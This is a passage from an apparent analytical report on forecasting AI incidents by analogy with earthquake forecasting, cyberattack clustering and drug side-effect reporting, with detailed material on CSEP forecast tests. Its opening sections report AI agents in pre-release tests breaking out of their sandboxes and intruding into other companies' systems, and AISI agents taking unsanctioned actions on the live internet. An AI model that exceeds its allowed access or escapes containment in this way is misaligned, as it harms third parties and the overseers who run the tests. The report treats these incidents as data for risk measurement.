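The discoveries were self-exciting, in that each publication temporarily raised the rate at which people found older cases. A self-exciting model fitted to the publication dates would give a high branching ratio and forecast further intrusions for the autumn. It might forecast the number of new database entries quite well, since Google's disclosure did follow, but a security team couldn't use it to tell whether agents were breaking into systems more often than in the spring.

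The intrusions also had a common cause. According to a news report quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), the testing company Irregular ran the test in which Google's Gemini broke into three companies and was also involved in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic cases to configuration errors that left the models connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agent got out by exploiting an unknown vulnerability. If a contractor makes the same mistake for several customers, it will produce several incidents without one triggering another. In the formula, the mistake belongs in the second term, with the date of the faulty set-up replacing the release date.

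The link with model releases is weaker, and incidents may come before a release rather than after it. Anthropic's four intrusions took place in evaluations that the company regularly runs before release, and the January one involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A study that starts counting on release day would miss such incidents.

#### How many tests were there?

Anthropic published a measure of exposure, which developers rarely do. Its first search covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of them, or 4.3 per 100,000, led to the three intrusions. The company later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. With the January case, the total is seven runs, or 1.5 per 100 million. The models' behaviour in the tests was the same, but the second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because most of the added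 transcripts did not come from hacking exercises and so offered much less opportunity for an intrusion.

AISI's figures come from the other extreme. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and AISI's *Incident Report* states that it also switched off some safety filters. In the technical paper, which Willison quotes, AISI counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts, and it knew of no resulting harm. A forecaster who pooled AISI's tests with Anthropic's would get a rate that didn't apply to either set.

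The Meta case also shows how publication can multiply entries. The OECD's monitor has two entries dated 6 August, the day after Meta's disclosure, that seem to describe the same event. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports that no damage occurred, but *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports that the model altered another company's systems, which counts as harm to property. Counted as two incidents, the entries look like a cluster, and a severity scale could place them at different levels.

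### Cyberattacks and published vulnerabilities

Cyberattacks also cluster, and they are a closer parallel to AI incidents than earthquakes are, because people carry them out and flaws in shared software make them possible. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which self-exciting models described the dependence between data breaches more realistically than Poisson models did. In a simulated example from the paper, each attack triggers 0.6 others on average, so 27 attacks that arise independently lead to an average total of 67.5.

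Some of this apparent contagion has an outside cause. When someone publishes a vulnerability in widely used software, many attackers can exploit it at once without copying one another. In *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023) use one term for self-excitation, in which earlier attacks trigger later ones, and another for the publication of vulnerabilities, much like the imitation and release terms for AI. They fitted the model to a public list of attacks and to official databases of vulnerabilities. When they selected the vulnerabilities more carefully, the estimated degree of self-excitation fell by nearly half.

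A fall of that size matters to an insurer because if the branching ratio were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the average cluster would shrink from 2.5 attacks to 1.4. The choice of list also matters. Attackers exploit only a small minority of the thousands of vulnerabilities that appear each year, so a list of all of them mostly adds noise. A study of AI releases would have the same problem if it included every minor update.

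The second phase of their model begins when defenders respond, for instance by repairing the software, and each attack then triggers fewer others. The AI equivalent would be a company correcting or withdrawing a model. A company can do this within hours for a chatbot on its own servers, but it cannot recall a face-swapping program that people have already downloaded.

Callegaro and colleagues also point out that losses per attack may rise during a cluster, although they lacked the data to include this in their model. If AI incidents behave the same way, a forecast that draws each incident's severity independently will underestimate the harm in the worst months.

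### Side effects of new drugs

Drug regulators have long studied voluntary reports about products with a known launch date. In 1984 the British physician J. C. P. Weber observed that reports of side effects from anti-inflammatory drugs rose until about the end of a drug's second year on the market and then fell, even though prescriptions kept rising. Doctors are keener to report reactions to an unfamiliar drug, and once a side effect is well known they see less reason to report it again.

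This became known as the Weber effect, and it suggests that a fall in reported AI incidents may not reflect an improvement. Few newspapers will cover a chatbot inventing a court case once it has happened many times. In the formula, the reported share q(t) rises at the release and then declines, while the true rate may still be rising.

Later research casts doubt on whether the Weber effect is regular enough for an analyst to correct for it. *The Weber Effect and the United States Food and Drug Administration's Adverse Event Reporting System* (Hoffman et al., 2014) examined 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010 and found that most did not follow the pattern. Reporting habits had changed since Weber's time, and they differ between countries and between kinds of drug. For AI, estimating the reporting curve for each type of incident, or comparing the press record with a mandatory one, is more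 sensible than adopting a standard curve.

### A workable test

A researcher could test for clustering after releases with data that mostly exist already, apart from the usage figures.

1. Choose the releases by a written rule, such as every flagship model that three named companies open to the public in a given year. Publish the list of dates before looking at any incidents.
2. Count only incidents with a known date of occurrence, and note which product each one involved. Then wait for late reports. For recent deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues found that about 98% reach AIID within four months, but self-driving incidents need longer.
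3. Compare the 30 days after each release with the 30 days before it, using incidents per unit of use. For a wholly new model, the comparison has to cover the company's older models as well, since the new one had no users before.
4. Do the same for placebo dates, chosen at random from days without a release. If 200 out of 1,000 random sets of dates show an increase as large as the real one, the real one is unremarkable.
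5. Repeat the analysis with dates of publication, and again with incidents that the release could not have affected, such as robotaxi collisions after the launch of a chatbot. If those rise too, the cause is probably the reporters or the editors.

Suppose there were 12 incidents in the 30 days before a release and 20 in the 30 days after, while use grew by half. The ratio of incidents per unit of use, after versus before, is (20/1.5)/12 = 1.11, so an apparent increase of 67% shrinks to 11%.

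The test needs many releases or a common type of incident. In mid-2025, AIID recorded about 13 deepfake incidents a month. With a single release, that rate would have to rise to about two and a half times its previous level for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. With ten releases, an increase of about 40% would be enough, or about 50% if monthly counts keep varying as much as they have so far. Self-driving incidents are so rare in AIID that their rate would have to more than triple even with ten releases. A Poisson process with a constant rate would therefore be hard to distinguish from one with a moderate burst after every release.

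### Overlapping windows

Releases now follow one another so closely that 30 days is too long a window for counting incidents after each one. Google had opened Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users by 28 October 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. The testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

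Every day from 28 October to 18 December falls within 30 days after at least one of these four dates, and the days from 18 to 27 November fall within 30 days after all of them. The "before" period for Neon contains three other releases. The researcher also has no days left to use as placebo dates, except in earlier, quieter years, when the models, their users and the press were all different.

Shorter windows would reduce the overlap but would miss any harm that takes weeks to develop, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot. Another option is to estimate all the releases together, with a separate A_k for each. This works only if incidents can be matched to products, because two models released a day or two apart have almost identical response curves, and the dates alone are not enough to determine which one caused an incident. But press reports often name only "ChatGPT" or "an AI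 tool", and an editor cannot recover the version afterwards.

Staggered launches can help separate the effect of one company's release from the effects of others. Companies sometimes open a feature in the United States weeks or months before they offer it in Europe, or give it to paying customers first. If incidents rise among people who have the feature and stay level among those still waiting, other companies' releases can't easily explain the difference, because those reached both groups. The researcher would need to know the country of each incident and the user's account type. AIID usually lists the country, but only the company knows the account type.

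## How earthquake forecasts are tested and how they have done

Five similar earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck Parkfield, a hamlet on the San Andreas fault in central California, since 1857, most recently in 1966. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, expected the next one before 1993, and researchers set up instruments to record any warning signs. The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than eleven years after the forecast period ended. The instruments recorded the rupture at close range, but Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, found no obvious precursors and concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable.

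The earthquake did have roughly the expected size and location, so the prediction could be called a partial success. *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* objects that the prediction was too vague, and that an earthquake fitting its general description was reasonably likely to occur by chance. A rough calculation supports the objection. Five earthquakes struck in the 109 years to 1966, or about one every 22 years. If they followed a Poisson process at that rate, the chance of one striking between the prediction and the end of 1992 was about 30%, and the chance of one by September 2004 was nearly 60%. The 38-year wait is not unusual either, since about 17% of gaps would be at least that long.

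After nineteen years, seismologists had one outcome and did not agree on how to score it. To learn more, they needed forecasts that covered many earthquakes and scoring rules that were fixed in advance.

### Fixing the rules in advance

In the early 2000s, USGS and the Southern California Earthquake Center, a research consortium, started the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) experiment. *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I* (Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2013) describes its design. The experiment covered earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more in a defined region around California over five years from 1 January 2006. The organisers specified the catalogue, how to process it and the proposed tests. Modellers submitted 17 forecasts and could not change them once the period had begun.

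The successor to RELM is the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international network of researchers that began its tests in California in 2007. By 2018 its testing centres in California, New Zealand, Japan and Europe were evaluating more than 400 models and versions of models. Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues (2018), in *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*, explain why CSEP insists on prospective tests. In a retrospective test, a modeller compares a model with earthquakes that have already happened. A pseudo-prospective test is stricter, because the modeller fits the model to the earlier part of the record and tests it on the later part. But the modeller may already know what the later part contains and, perhaps without noticing, build a model that suits it. A prospective test prevents this by using earthquakes that had not occurred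 when the model was built.

For the daily forecasts in California, CSEP divided the region into 7,682 cells, each 0.1 degrees (about 10 kilometres) across, and divided magnitudes into steps of 0.1. A forecast for one day therefore consists of nearly 392,000 expected numbers of earthquakes, most of them tiny. Modellers submitted computer programs, which the centre installed and ran every day without their involvement. All the programs received the same earthquake catalogue, which researchers later used to score the forecasts, as Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025) explain in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*.

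### The number test

The simplest test compares the total number of earthquakes with the forecast. If the forecast is λ and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of exactly k earthquakes is

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

Suppose a model forecasts 10 earthquakes and 17 occur. Under that forecast, the chance of 17 or more is 0.027. The usual test rejects a forecast if the count falls in the lowest or highest 2.5% of the distribution, so this forecast barely passes. It would fail with 18 earthquakes, since the chance of 18 or more is 0.014.

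Earthquakes trigger one another, however, so their counts vary more than a Poisson process allows. If each earthquake directly triggers half an earthquake on average, the variance of the counts over a long period is four times the mean. CSEP's alternative is the negative binomial distribution, whose variance the analyst can set separately:

P(k) = Γ(r + k) / (Γ(r) × k!) × p^r × (1 − p)^k

Here p is the mean divided by the variance, r is the mean times p/(1 − p), and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With a mean of 10 and a variance of 40, p is 0.25 and r is 3.33.

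| | Poisson | Negative binomial, variance 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 17 or more | 2.7% | 14.5% |
| Chance of 18 or more | 1.4% | 12% |
| Counts that pass the test | 4 to 17 | 1 to 25 |

Under the second distribution, 17 or 18 earthquakes are unremarkable. The wider range treats clustered earthquakes more fairly but makes the test much easier to pass. A forecast of 10 passes even if 25 earthquakes occur. In its long Californian test, CSEP estimated the variance from the historical catalogue, so passing meant that the forecast total was compatible with the observed one, given how much counts had varied in the past. It did not mean that the model described the variation correctly.

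Taroni, Marzocchi and colleagues used a different remedy for the Italian tests in *Prospective CSEP evaluation of 1-day, 3-month, and 5-year earthquake forecasts* (2018). They kept the Poisson distribution but rejected forecasts at the 1% level instead of the 5% level. In the example, this raises the highest passing count from 17 to 19, a small allowance if earthquakes cluster strongly.

### Magnitudes, places and information gain

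A model can forecast the right number of earthquakes but get their sizes wrong. For the magnitude test, the analyst scales the forecast to the observed total, so that only the proportions of small and large earthquakes matter. The analyst then simulates 10,000 sets of magnitudes from the forecast. The forecast fails if the observed magnitudes are less probable under it than nearly all of the simulated sets. A spatial test does the same for locations.

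These tests show whether a forecast is compatible with the data, but not which of two compatible forecasts is better. For that, seismologists compare likelihoods. Each forecast implies a probability for the count that occurred in every bin, meaning every combination of place and magnitude. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the forecast's log-likelihood. For a Poisson forecast of λ in a bin where k earthquakes occurred, the contribution is

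k ln λ − λ − ln k!

When the analyst subtracts the log-likelihood of forecast B from that of forecast A, the last term cancels. Dividing by the number of earthquakes, N, gives the information gain per earthquake:

gain = average of ln(λ_A / λ_B) over the earthquakes − (N_A − N_B) / N

The average uses the rates in the bins where the earthquakes occurred, and N_A and N_B are the total numbers of earthquakes forecast by each model. Suppose 20 earthquakes occur and both models forecast 20. If A's rate was twice B's in every bin where an earthquake occurred, A's gain is ln 2, or 0.69. Doubling B's rate in every bin would not achieve the same gain, because A's total would then be 40, the second term would subtract 1, and the gain would be −0.31.

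A model's information gain can drop sharply if it gives a very low rate to even one earthquake that happens. If A gave one of the 20 earthquakes only a thousandth of B's rate, and the totals stayed equal, its gain would fall from 0.69 to 0.31 despite good results on the other 19. Taroni and colleagues therefore also used a gambling score, which treats forecasts as bets between the models, with roughly the same amount to win or lose on each outcome. The information gain favours models that never fail badly, while the gambling score favours models that do better on average. An emergency planner should probably give more weight to the information gain.

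A newer version of the information gain counts only whether a bin had any earthquakes, so 15 aftershocks in one bin count the same as one earthquake. This reduces the influence of a single large sequence on the result.

### Five years in California

Between 2006 and 2010, 31 earthquakes reached the RELM threshold, according to *Evaluating the RELM Test Results* (Turcotte, Holliday and colleagues, 2012). After the first part of that period, *First results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models experiment* (Schorlemmer, Zechar and colleagues, 2010) reported that most of the models were consistent with the observations and that one model best forecast the distribution of earthquakes.

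With 31 events, any forecast between about 21 and 44 passes the Poisson number test, so consistency with the observed count is a modest achievement. Comparing the models with one another is more informative, because each earthquake's location helps distinguish them. Over five to ten years, forecasts based on past earthquakes, including the many small ones down to magnitude 2, predicted the locations of moderate and strong earthquakes better than many forecasts based on faults, tectonics or measurements of the ground's slow deformation. California's official long-term model later used the smoothing method from one of these forecasts based on past earthquakes.

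UCERF2, the official model of the time, also did well. Government agencies used it for the hazard estimates behind Californian building codes and insurance rates. Schorlemmer and colleagues report that it was consistent with moderate and strong earthquakes from 2007 to 2016 and had more skill than most competing RELM models. But this result concerns earthquakes of around magnitude 5, and building codes mainly guard against much larger ones.

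Researchers then tried to improve on the best RELM forecast by combining it with others. In retrospective tests, some combinations did significantly better. *Prospective Evaluation of Multiplicative Hybrid Earthquake Forecast Models for California* tested 16 of them on the 40 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more between 2011 and 2020, and none was significantly more informative than the original forecast. Forty earthquakes are too few to rule out a small improvement, but the advantage found in the old data did not carry over to the new, which is the kind of failure prospective tests are meant to reveal.

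### Ten years in Italy

CSEP began three experiments in Italy in 2009, with forecasts for one day, three months and five years. Over the first five years, 97 earthquakes reached magnitude 3.95, and 14 of those reached 4.95. The 97 included the 2012 sequence in Emilia, which killed 27 people.

All four one-day models matched the number and magnitudes of the earthquakes, and a version of ETAS, the standard self-exciting model, also matched their locations. None of the three-month models was consistent with the data. They assumed a rate that was constant over time, which is a poor assumption for a quarter in which a large aftershock sequence may begin. Weighted averages of the one-day models passed all the tests and did as well as the best single model. An agency that does not know in advance which model will perform best can therefore use an average with little loss of accuracy.

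The five-year forecasts covered only earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or above, so the first evaluation was based on 14 events, several from one sequence. Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues (2024) extended the test to ten years in *Evaluation of a decade-long prospective earthquake forecasting experiment in Italy*. The models' ranking remained stable, and the researchers suggest that ten years may be enough to start separating good forecasts from poor ones. The best models used fault information and earthquake catalogues spanning more than a century. No model adequately reproduced how earthquakes cluster in space.

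This differs from the Californian result, where the locations of recent small earthquakes were more useful for forecasting than most geological information. In Italy, some models based on recent instrumental records did poorly, including several that used local differences in the b-value to identify where large earthquakes were more likely. One reason may be that Italy's written records go back many centuries, much further than California's. A type of forecast that does well in one country still needs to be tested in others.

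### Daily forecasts in California

*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, August 2026) reports the largest prospective test so far. The test covered 51,625 daily forecasts that the centre produced with 27 models between August 2007 and August 2018. In those eleven years, 597 earthquakes reached magnitude 3.95, the threshold for 21 of the models.

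Only two of the 21 models passed the number test with a Poisson distribution, but 20 passed with a negative binomial one. A version of STEP, a model that adds aftershock forecasts to a long-term map, forecast 254 earthquakes over about eight years, and 246 occurred. The longest-running version of ETAS forecast 678, 17% more than the 579 that occurred. Nine of the 21 models came within 20% of the observed number. Nobody adjusted the models' productivity settings during the experiment, so this is good evidence that such models can forecast the long-run number of moderate earthquakes.

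Locations were harder to forecast. Fifteen models passed the spatial test. The oldest ETAS version spread its forecasts too widely, and STEP concentrated them in too few cells. Models that adjusted their smoothing to the local density of earthquakes did better.

Bayona and colleagues also compared the daily models with the fixed long-term map that had done best in RELM. The gains below use the newer score, so they are per cell with at least one earthquake. Models joined and left during the experiment, so the rows compare different sets of models.

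| Period | Earthquakes | Among the best daily models | Gain over the fixed map |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2007 to January 2009 | 69 | STEP | 1.25 |
| January 2009 to September 2010 | 214 | STEP and ETAS | About 5.85 |
| September 2010 to July 2012 | 72 (smaller region) | Newer version of STEP | 2.12 |
| July to October 2012 | 27 | STEP | 0.81, not significant |
| January 2013 to July 2016 | 131 | Average of ETAS and a smoothing model | 4.16 |
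| October 2016 to August 2018 | 38 | ETAS with a changing background | 1.91 |

A gain of 5.85 corresponds to a rate roughly 350 times higher in the right places. The large gains come from periods with large aftershock sequences, such as the one after the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of April 2010. In the final, quieter period, the factor was about seven. Schorlemmer and colleagues also report gains of two to three orders of magnitude over constant-rate models during major aftershock sequences. The clearest skill earthquake forecasters have shown is estimating where the rate has risen, and by roughly how much, once a sequence has begun. They do this far better than a long-term map can.

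The models cannot predict when a sequence will begin. Every available model forecast too few earthquakes for the days on which four major sequences started. After the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake, the forecasts stayed too low for about another day before two of the three models caught up. The forecasts failed partly because the centre issued them at midnight, so the forecast covering an earthquake at noon and its aftershocks that afternoon was made before any of them occurred. Updating the forecasts after every earthquake would have captured some of the aftershocks, but not the first shock.

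For the two weeks after most of these shocks, more than 80% of the models matched the daily counts, but even a crude forecast would usually have done so. The catalogue averages only 0.15 earthquakes a day, so most days had none, and on a typical day the models' range included both zero and one. Most models also passed after the magnitude 6.0 Napa earthquake of August 2014, which had no aftershocks of magnitude 3.95 or more, because their range included zero.

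In August 2012, a swarm of earthquakes near Brawley, possibly caused by the pumping of fluid into a geothermal field, did not behave like aftershocks. It produced nine earthquakes above the threshold on its first day and none in the following two weeks. No daily model forecast significantly better than the fixed map in that period.

#### What the centre actually tests

One model did worse than the fixed map in several periods, and a related one forecast earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more at over 4,000 times the rate its creators had published. Bayona and colleagues recommend a review of the code. CSEP ran the programs exactly as submitted, so a suspected programming error persisted for years. The results therefore apply to the programs as submitted, and the methods behind them may be better than their scores.

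### New Zealand after Darfield and Kaikōura

A magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Darfield, in New Zealand's Canterbury region, in September 2010, and a magnitude 6.2 earthquake devastated the city of Christchurch in February 2011. In the prospective results summarised by Bayona and colleagues, the ETAS forecast was consistent with the total number of earthquakes in the six months after Darfield, which include the Christchurch earthquake. A model that relies on the proximity of past earthquakes forecast significantly too few.

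ETAS successfully forecast the number of aftershocks, but that does not mean it identified Christchurch as the place or February as the month. The same number of aftershocks could have caused much less damage if the largest had struck open country.

After the magnitude 7.8 Kaikōura earthquake of 2016, by contrast, ETAS and STEP forecast significantly too many earthquakes over three months. Researchers attribute part of the excess to a difference in how two data systems calculated magnitudes, which had distorted the ETAS settings. Bayona and colleagues suggest that using a background rate that stayed constant over time may also have contributed. Earthquake sequences also differ in how many aftershocks they produce, so a model fitted to the average will sometimes forecast far too many or far too few.

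The Canterbury earthquakes were also used to test physics-based models, which calculate how one rupture changes the stress on nearby faults. The first such models had performed poorly in a retrospective test on California's 1992 Landers sequence. According to Schorlemmer and colleagues, a later generation did much better on Canterbury, but this test was also retrospective. Running these models in real time is difficult because they need a map of how far each part of the fault slipped, and seismologists may not have a good one until days after the earthquake.

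### Official aftershock forecasts

Italy's system is unusual because it forecasts continuously instead of starting after a large earthquake. Every midnight, and after each earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or more, it calculates the probability of further earthquakes in each of 8,993 cells over the coming week. It uses a weighted average of ETAS, a close relative of ETAS, and STEP. The forecasts go to the civil protection authorities, not the public.

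Spassiani, Falcone and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy*, checked the real-time forecasts from January 2013 to May 2020, when 172 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occurred in the forecast area. The system forecast fewer earthquakes than occurred. Most of the shortfall came from the sequence that began at Amatrice in central Italy in August 2016 and reached magnitude 6.5 that October.

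Spassiani and colleagues attribute the shortfall to small aftershocks missing from the catalogue. The model uses each recorded earthquake to forecast others, so it forecasts too few when some are missing. When they repeated the test without the first day after each of the six largest shocks, the shortfall shrank greatly, and leaving out only the first six hours gave similar results. This supports their explanation but doesn't settle it, because the first hours contain the most aftershocks. If the sequence was simply more productive than average, leaving those hours out would shrink the shortfall too. Those hours are also when a forecast matters most to the authorities. The operators have since applied an empirical correction.

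The automated American system uses the Reasenberg–Jones model, which combines the Omori–Utsu decay of aftershocks with the Gutenberg–Richter law. The model attributes all aftershocks to the main shock and ignores those triggered by other aftershocks. USGS is developing a version of ETAS to replace it, and already runs a global ETAS model manually for complicated American sequences and for foreign earthquakes with an estimated death toll above 100. Bayona and colleagues describe the automated system but don't score it. However, they do report results for STEP, which also uses the Reasenberg–Jones model for aftershocks. The original version of STEP forecast 398 earthquakes in about six years, 20% more than the 332 that occurred, and concentrated them in too small an area.

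Zhu (2026) provides more direct evidence in *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models*, which compares the USGS model with a neural network called QuakeGen on 80 main shocks from 2024 and 2025. Both models received data on the first 1.6 hours of aftershocks. QuakeGen forecast the locations of later aftershocks more accurately at every horizon from three hours to thirty days. For example, after the magnitude 7.5 earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula in January 2024, the aftershocks stretched about 150 kilometres along a fault. QuakeGen reproduced this elongated shape, whereas the USGS model spread the aftershocks in a broad circle.

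Zhu describes the test as strictly prospective because the network trained only on data up to 2023. By CSEP's definition it is pseudo-prospective, since the earthquakes had already occurred when the paper appeared. Zhu also discarded sequences with fewer than 100 aftershocks, although no forecaster can know that number in the first two hours. The comparison of locations is probably still valid despite this selection, but the comparison of counts leaves out the quiet sequences, for which an official forecast is most likely to be too high.

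### Neural networks against ETAS

Several groups have reported good results on earthquakes with neural networks, which can learn patterns that ETAS does not contain. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) found serious flaws in the benchmark behind many of these results. The benchmark used Japanese earthquakes but left out November 2010 to December 2011, a period that includes the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake, the largest recorded in Japan. It also alternated training and test periods, so a network could learn about a main shock in one month by training on its aftershocks in the next.

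Stockman and colleagues built a benchmark from Californian catalogues for 1971 to 2021, with all test periods after the training periods. They compared five networks with ETAS, and none outperformed it. Two of the networks, SMASH and DSTPP, could simulate whole days of earthquakes, so CSEP's tests could be run on them. The table gives the share of days on which each model passed the number test, which a perfectly calibrated model would pass on about 95% of days.

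| Catalogue | ETAS | SMASH | DSTPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All California | 95.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| Southern California | 92.6% | 69.6% | 27.4% |
| San Jacinto fault, first catalogue | 95.4% | 81.7% | 85.7% |
| San Jacinto fault, second catalogue | 88.3% | 69.3% | 0.5% |
| Salton Sea | 93.6% | 75.8% | 87.7% |

Stockman and colleagues write that ETAS performed best across all datasets and tests, but in their own figures DSTPP beat ETAS on one measure of the number forecasts in three of the five catalogues. That measure checks whether the observed counts fell evenly across each model's forecast distribution, as they should. All the models did poorly on the busiest days.

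ETAS had an important advantage because none of the five neural networks used the magnitudes of past earthquakes, so they treated a magnitude 7 the same as a magnitude 3. Some also considered as few as 20 past events, while ETAS uses the whole record. The networks did worst in large sequences, where these limits matter most. They came closest to ETAS or beat it in quiet periods, when ETAS assumes a constant background rate but the real rate drifts. The benchmark therefore shows that these networks were not ready for official use, but not that neural networks cannot beat ETAS.

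QuakeGen avoids both problems in part. It uses data from the month before the forecast to generate maps of earthquake counts and largest magnitudes, rather than generating earthquakes one at a time. Zhu found that a single QuakeGen model scored higher than ETAS fitted separately to each area, both for locations and for the daily rate, on two of the same Californian areas in 2016 and 2017. Zhu more cautiously summarises the result as a match. The next step would be to install the program at a testing centre and compare its forecasts with future earthquakes.

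Small choices in how the models are set up can decide such comparisons. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) reports that its first ETAS model was fitted to an unfiltered catalogue, so it was not trained on the same data as the other models. A simpler statistical model in the same study forecast up to 9,957 events after a magnitude 7.0 sequence, because its formula grew exponentially beyond the range of the data. The version of ETAS also matters. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) compared two versions month by month from 2000 to 2023. The one whose background rate varied from place to place did better, so a neural network that beats only the other version has not beaten ETAS as seismologists now use it.

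### The cost in time, and changes to the catalogue

Prospective tests are slow. The last daily forecast in the Californian experiment was made in August 2018, and the full evaluation appeared eight years later, nineteen years after the first forecast. Many of the models were out of date by then. Most models also missed some days, mainly because of technical problems, and the centre had to replace the original STEP model because its software had become obsolete.

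CSEP has since moved away from running everything at a few centres. In 2022 it released open software for scoring forecasts, and later a program that packages an experiment's rules, data and models so that others can repeat it. In 2025 Serafini and colleagues published the daily Californian forecasts as a database. Anyone with a new model can now compare it with 25 others on the same days, without waiting ten years. This comparison is only pseudo-prospective, but it can rule out weak models before the long prospective test begins.

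The catalogue can also change after a forecast is issued, because agencies revise locations and magnitudes as they analyse more recordings. A forecast can use only the entries available when it was issued, while the later evaluation can use revised ones. CSEP handles this by naming an authoritative catalogue in advance and forbidding modellers and testers to reinterpret what it lists. If an agency lowers an earthquake's magnitude from 4.0 to 3.9 and this puts it below the test's threshold, it no longer counts, even if a modeller disagrees. Because the forecasts stay fixed, researchers can score them again with a corrected catalogue or a better test.

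At b = 1, a revision that adds 0.1 to every magnitude raises the number of earthquakes above a fixed threshold by 26%, which is more than the error of many of the daily models over the whole experiment. A model fitted to the old magnitudes would then fail the number test even though the earthquakes themselves had not changed.

### Too few large earthquakes

Nearly all the evidence for skill comes from moderate earthquakes. In the daily Californian test, every model passed CSEP's magnitude test, and 20 of 21 passed a second one. But most of the models used some version of the Gutenberg–Richter law, so their magnitude forecasts differed little. With 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more and b = 1, the expected number of magnitude 6.95 or more is only 0.6. A model that doubled the rate of these larger earthquakes would have forecast 1.2, and no test could distinguish between forecasts of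 0.6 and 1.2.

The two Californian periods from 2006 to 2020 contain 71 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more. At b = 1, about one in a hundred of these would reach 6.95, or about one every 21 years. A tester would need roughly 190 years, enough for about nine such earthquakes at this rate, to have an 80% chance of telling it from a rate twice as high at the usual 5% significance level. The test would take longer if large earthquakes cluster. Schorlemmer and colleagues similarly conclude that meaningful tests of how large earthquakes behave in one region may take decades or centuries.

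Testing forecasts worldwide shortens the wait. About 17 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more occur each year, so the same comparison would take about six months for a global rate. For magnitude 8 or more, it would take about five years if the Gutenberg–Richter law holds at that magnitude. In the first two years of one global test, a forecast that combined past earthquakes with measurements of the Earth's deformation did better than forecasts based on either alone. But a forecast could pass every global test and still be badly wrong about a particular area, such as the faults under Los Angeles.

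## Criticism of earthquake forecasting and the replies

The forecasts builders need most, those of large earthquakes in a particular place, are the hardest to test. Some statisticians and seismologists think governments should stop relying on these forecasts, and one group wants to abandon the standard method for making them. Anyone who forecasts rare, severe AI incidents will face many of the same objections and will have a much shorter record to answer them with.

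### What a 70% chance means

In 1999 a working group of more than 100 geologists, seismologists, geophysicists and mathematicians estimated a 70% chance, give or take 10 percentage points, of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay region before 2030 (USGS, *Calculating the Earthquake Odds*). Stark and Freedman examined what this figure could mean in *What is the Chance of an Earthquake?* (2009), an essay that first appeared in 2003. They concluded that none of the standard interpretations of probability applies to it, and that both the 70% and the margin of error were shaky.

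In *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain*, Stark (2022) considers three interpretations of probability and objects to applying each of them to the 70% forecast. Unlike the roll of a die, whose faces are alike, the Bay Area's future doesn't divide into equally likely outcomes. Probability can also mean how often something happens over many trials, such as the share of heads in a long series of coin tosses, but nobody can repeat the same thirty years. If probability instead expresses a degree of belief, the 70% describes the working group rather than the faults, and Stark sees no reason why anyone else should be bound by it.

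The remaining interpretation is that probability is a metaphor. Forecasters treat earthquakes as if someone dealt a card each year from a deck in which most cards are blank and a few show a magnitude, such as 6 or 8. They then argue over how many cards of each kind the deck contains and how well the dealer shuffles. Stark objects that nothing in the physics of earthquakes shows that there is such a deck.

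Critics also argue that a past rate of one magnitude 8 earthquake per century does not establish a 1% chance of one next year. Suppose you belong to a group of 100 people, one of whom is called Philip. It would be silly to say that you have a 1% chance of being Philip. Similarly, if one of the 100 will die next year, whether you have a 1% chance of dying depends on how the victim is chosen. You would have that chance if the group drew lots, but not if the tallest person were shot.

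In *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems* (2014), Marzocchi and Jordan offer a way to give such probabilities a testable meaning. They develop it further in *Experimental concepts for testing probabilistic earthquake forecasting and seismic hazard models* (2018). The analyst first defines a collection of observations, some of them still in the future. For example, each of many sites might get a 1 if shaking there exceeds a stated level within fifty years and a 0 if it does not. The analyst must judge these observations to be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. Bruno de Finetti's theorem then implies that the sequence has a definite but unknown long-run frequency. The forecast probability is an estimate of that frequency, and enough observations can show it to be wrong.

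Different models usually give different estimates, so Marzocchi and Jordan treat the whole distribution of estimates as the forecast. They test the hypothesis that the true frequency is a draw from that distribution. If the data are inconsistent with this hypothesis, the models leave something out even when taken together.

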